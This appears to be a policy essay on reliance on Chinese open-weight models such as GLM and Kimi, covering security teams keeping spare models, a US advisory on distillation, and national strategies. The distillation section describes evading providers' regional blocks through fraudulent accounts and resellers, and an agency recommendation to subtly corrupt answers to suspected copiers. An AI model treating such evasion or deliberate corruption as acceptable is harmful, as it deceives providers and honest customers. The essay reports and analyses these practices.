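DoorDash's code reviewer shows how to keep the cost of switching models down. It sends simple work to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test*. In DoorDash's own test, the pair performed better and cost less than the earlier Anthropic-only set-up. Software that already chooses between two models can accept a third without a redesign.

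A security team that keeps a model in reserve for emergencies has much less to replace than Airbnb does, because it has no customers waiting and probably no custom training. It would need to install the new model, check that it can use the team's tools, and try it on a few old incidents, which might take a competent engineer a week or two. A team that discovers during a break-in that it needs a new model doesn't have that long. Hugging Face did change models in the middle of an investigation, but organizations with fewer AI engineers, such as most hospitals, might not be able to.

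Keeping a second model ready takes little extra hardware. Mistral Large 3, a French open-weight model from December 2025, has 675 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it and GLM-5.3 would take up 1,428 GB together, so both fit on a two-terabyte drive. The same eight-chip server can run them one at a time. The team should also store a working version of the server software, because later versions may stop supporting an old model.

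Switching is harder for an auditor, because a new grader's mistakes can distort comparisons with earlier years. The auditor would have to run both graders on the same answers for a while and work out how their results differ.

### The distillation advisory

The next Chinese models may depend partly on American ones. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of training their models on the outputs of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the developers have extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allegedly got around regional blocks through resellers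 known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

Some details in the advisory don't fit the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released them in August and September 2025. It also says Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out only five weeks before Kimi K3 and was offline for about half that time, so any such data probably came late in training.

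These problems don't disprove the main accusation, which Anthropic had made with more precise numbers in February. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. The American agencies agree that the technique is legitimate in itself, but object to the scale on which Chinese companies use it, the disguised access and the breach of the providers' terms. They also call it the core of those companies' strategy. According to Reuters, an American official considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

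For a hospital running GLM on an isolated server, whether Z.ai trained the model on Claude's answers is mostly a question of fair competition, because it doesn't affect the privacy of the hospital's logs. Anthropic also argues that such copying is a security risk, since developers who copy a model's abilities are unlikely to copy its safeguards. The missing safeguards make the copy more useful to attackers, but they don't put the hospital's own data at risk.

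If the advisory is right about Z.ai, Claude and GLM may share more mistakes than you would expect of models from different companies. That would make them less useful to defenders for checking each other's work.

The other problem is that the agencies themselves recommend that American companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. A Chinese developer that trained on the altered answers could pass the errors on to everyone who runs its model, including American hospitals. An honest customer might also receive altered answers by mistake. The agencies' warning signs include a new account that immediately runs at maximum usage, and an incident team that signed up in the middle of a break-in would match that description exactly.

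### American and European models

The House committees recommend a national effort to build American open-weight models and admit that current ones are not competitive enough. In the latest independent ranking they reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading public library, according to Bot Mutiny.

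| Model | Use for a defender | Licence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, US) | The larger version fits on one 80 GB chip; suited to sorting alerts or giving a second opinion | Apache 2.0, a permissive licence | Cloud companies and consultants |
| Nemotron (Nvidia, US) | Several sizes; Nvidia publishes much of the training data | Nvidia's own licence, which allows commercial use | Nvidia sells support |
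| Mistral Large 3 (France) | A large general model that needs a server about as big as GLM's | Apache 2.0 | Mistral helps customers install and adapt its models |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Up to 70 billion parameters; much weaker, but its makers publish the training data and methods | Apache 2.0 | Public universities and a Swiss telecoms company |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | Stronger than any of the others at finding and exploiting flaws | Z.ai's own licence | Mainly third parties; American firms need export-control advice before working with Z.ai |

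An American model may well be good enough for routine work, and a team can check by running it on the same past incidents it would use to test GLM. There seems to be no public government test of Mistral Large 3's security skills comparable to those for GLM and Kimi, so its buyers have to rely more on their own trials.

Strong American open models are scarce for commercial reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to their best models, so publishing the weights would undercut their business. Nvidia has an incentive to release open models because people who run them still need chips.

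In September 2026, Congress advanced a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill doesn't appear to have become law. Publicity won't persuade a company like DoorDash to accept a worse or more expensive model, so paying to train American open models would probably achieve more. In 2025, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia already committed $152 million to open models from the Allen Institute for AI, the nonprofit that makes OLMo, but that is a small sum compared with what the leading laboratories spend.

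France has gone further by becoming a customer of Mistral. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the military and several public research bodies access to the company's models and services on infrastructure under French control. A ministry with such a contract can ask for help in an emergency, demand changes to the next version and deal with staff under French law, none of which it would get by downloading GLM. But the agreement ties France to one company, which still trains its models on American chips.

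### What can a country with no frontier laboratory do?

Most governments can't copy France, where the AI company Mistral raised €1.7 billion in a single funding round in September 2025. Mistral's models still don't match the best American or Chinese ones, and a country that spends less and starts later is unlikely to do better.

Even national projects often rely on foreign models. Singapore's government-backed AI programme built one version of its model for Southeast Asian languages on Qwen and another on Google's Gemma. South Korea wanted its national models to be home-grown, and in January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver from the competition to build them, partly because Naver's entry used a component from Qwen. Korea's rule makes sense if the aim is to learn how to train models, but Singapore's approach is more useful for a hospital that needs its logs read next week.

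A small country can realistically control where a model runs, who has tested it and whether a replacement is ready. Its cybersecurity agency could keep verified copies of several models from different countries, test them on local incidents and in the local language, and lend hospitals and water companies a server during an attack. Renting ten eight-chip servers all year would cost about $2.1 million at the assumed price of $3 per chip per hour. Staff would cost extra, but the total would be a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

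In January 2025, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the country would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers to address privacy concerns. The plan showed considerable confidence in self-hosting, because India and China are rivals with a disputed border. But it didn't address the risk of a backdoor, and around the same time the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office computers.

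### Who thinks the dependence is dangerous?

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee see a deliberate plan to make customers dependent on Chinese models. They cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen argue that leading Chinese developers are running at heavy losses with state support and will tighten their terms once customers depend on them. GLM-5.3's licence is mild evidence for this. DoorDash's evidence suggests that customers are only weakly tied to the models so far, but the ties could strengthen as companies build them into products and forget the models' origin.

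The committees also found Chinese military procurement records showing that one project called for running models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet, according to IANS. The chairmen are troubled that major American companies use some of the same model families. The network's isolation is the more useful detail for defenders, because the Chinese military is apparently taking the same precaution with its own country's models that a careful American hospital would.

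David Sacks wants the world to use American technology, and as President Trump's adviser he measured success in the AI race partly by market share. He therefore objects to limits that send customers to Chinese models. Looser filters would have helped Hugging Face, but an organization that can't let its data leave its own systems would still need model weights it could download.

Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, advises defenders to keep one ready. In 2025, it urged the White House to support open models, so it shares the chairmen's wish for more American ones.

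The closed laboratories have the opposite interest. In March 2025, OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-controlled and urged the US government to consider restricting Chinese models. It published gpt-oss five months later, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted the world to build on an open American foundation. Anthropic concentrates on misuse. It has a serious case, based on its tests of GLM-5.3, because nobody can withdraw a published model that is good at hacking. But that argument is more about which models developers publish than about which ones defenders use.

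Chinese commentators see the committees' inquiry as protectionism. Experts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called it political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. DoorDash's test supports the warning about costs. The complaint about politics is less convincing coming from China, which is writing its own export controls. Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing isn't cutting off supply now but is making clear that it can.

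Many Europeans and Indians worry about the United States as well as China. The EuroStack report, which Francesca Bria and colleagues wrote for Germany's Bertelsmann Foundation in 2025, called for about €300 billion of investment over ten years in European chips, cloud services and AI. The Centre for Future Generations puts more emphasis on the engineers and services around a model, an approach that would help European hospitals sooner. In their *Economic Survey* of January 2026, the Indian finance ministry's economists favoured small models for particular industries, a cheaper option than racing to build the largest.

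Their concern about America is reasonable. When Washington restricted Fable in June, the order covered all foreigners, including allies. A hospital in Lyon or Pune that uses Claude for daily work and keeps a copy of GLM in reserve depends on two foreign powers, but an order from either government would leave it with the other country's model.
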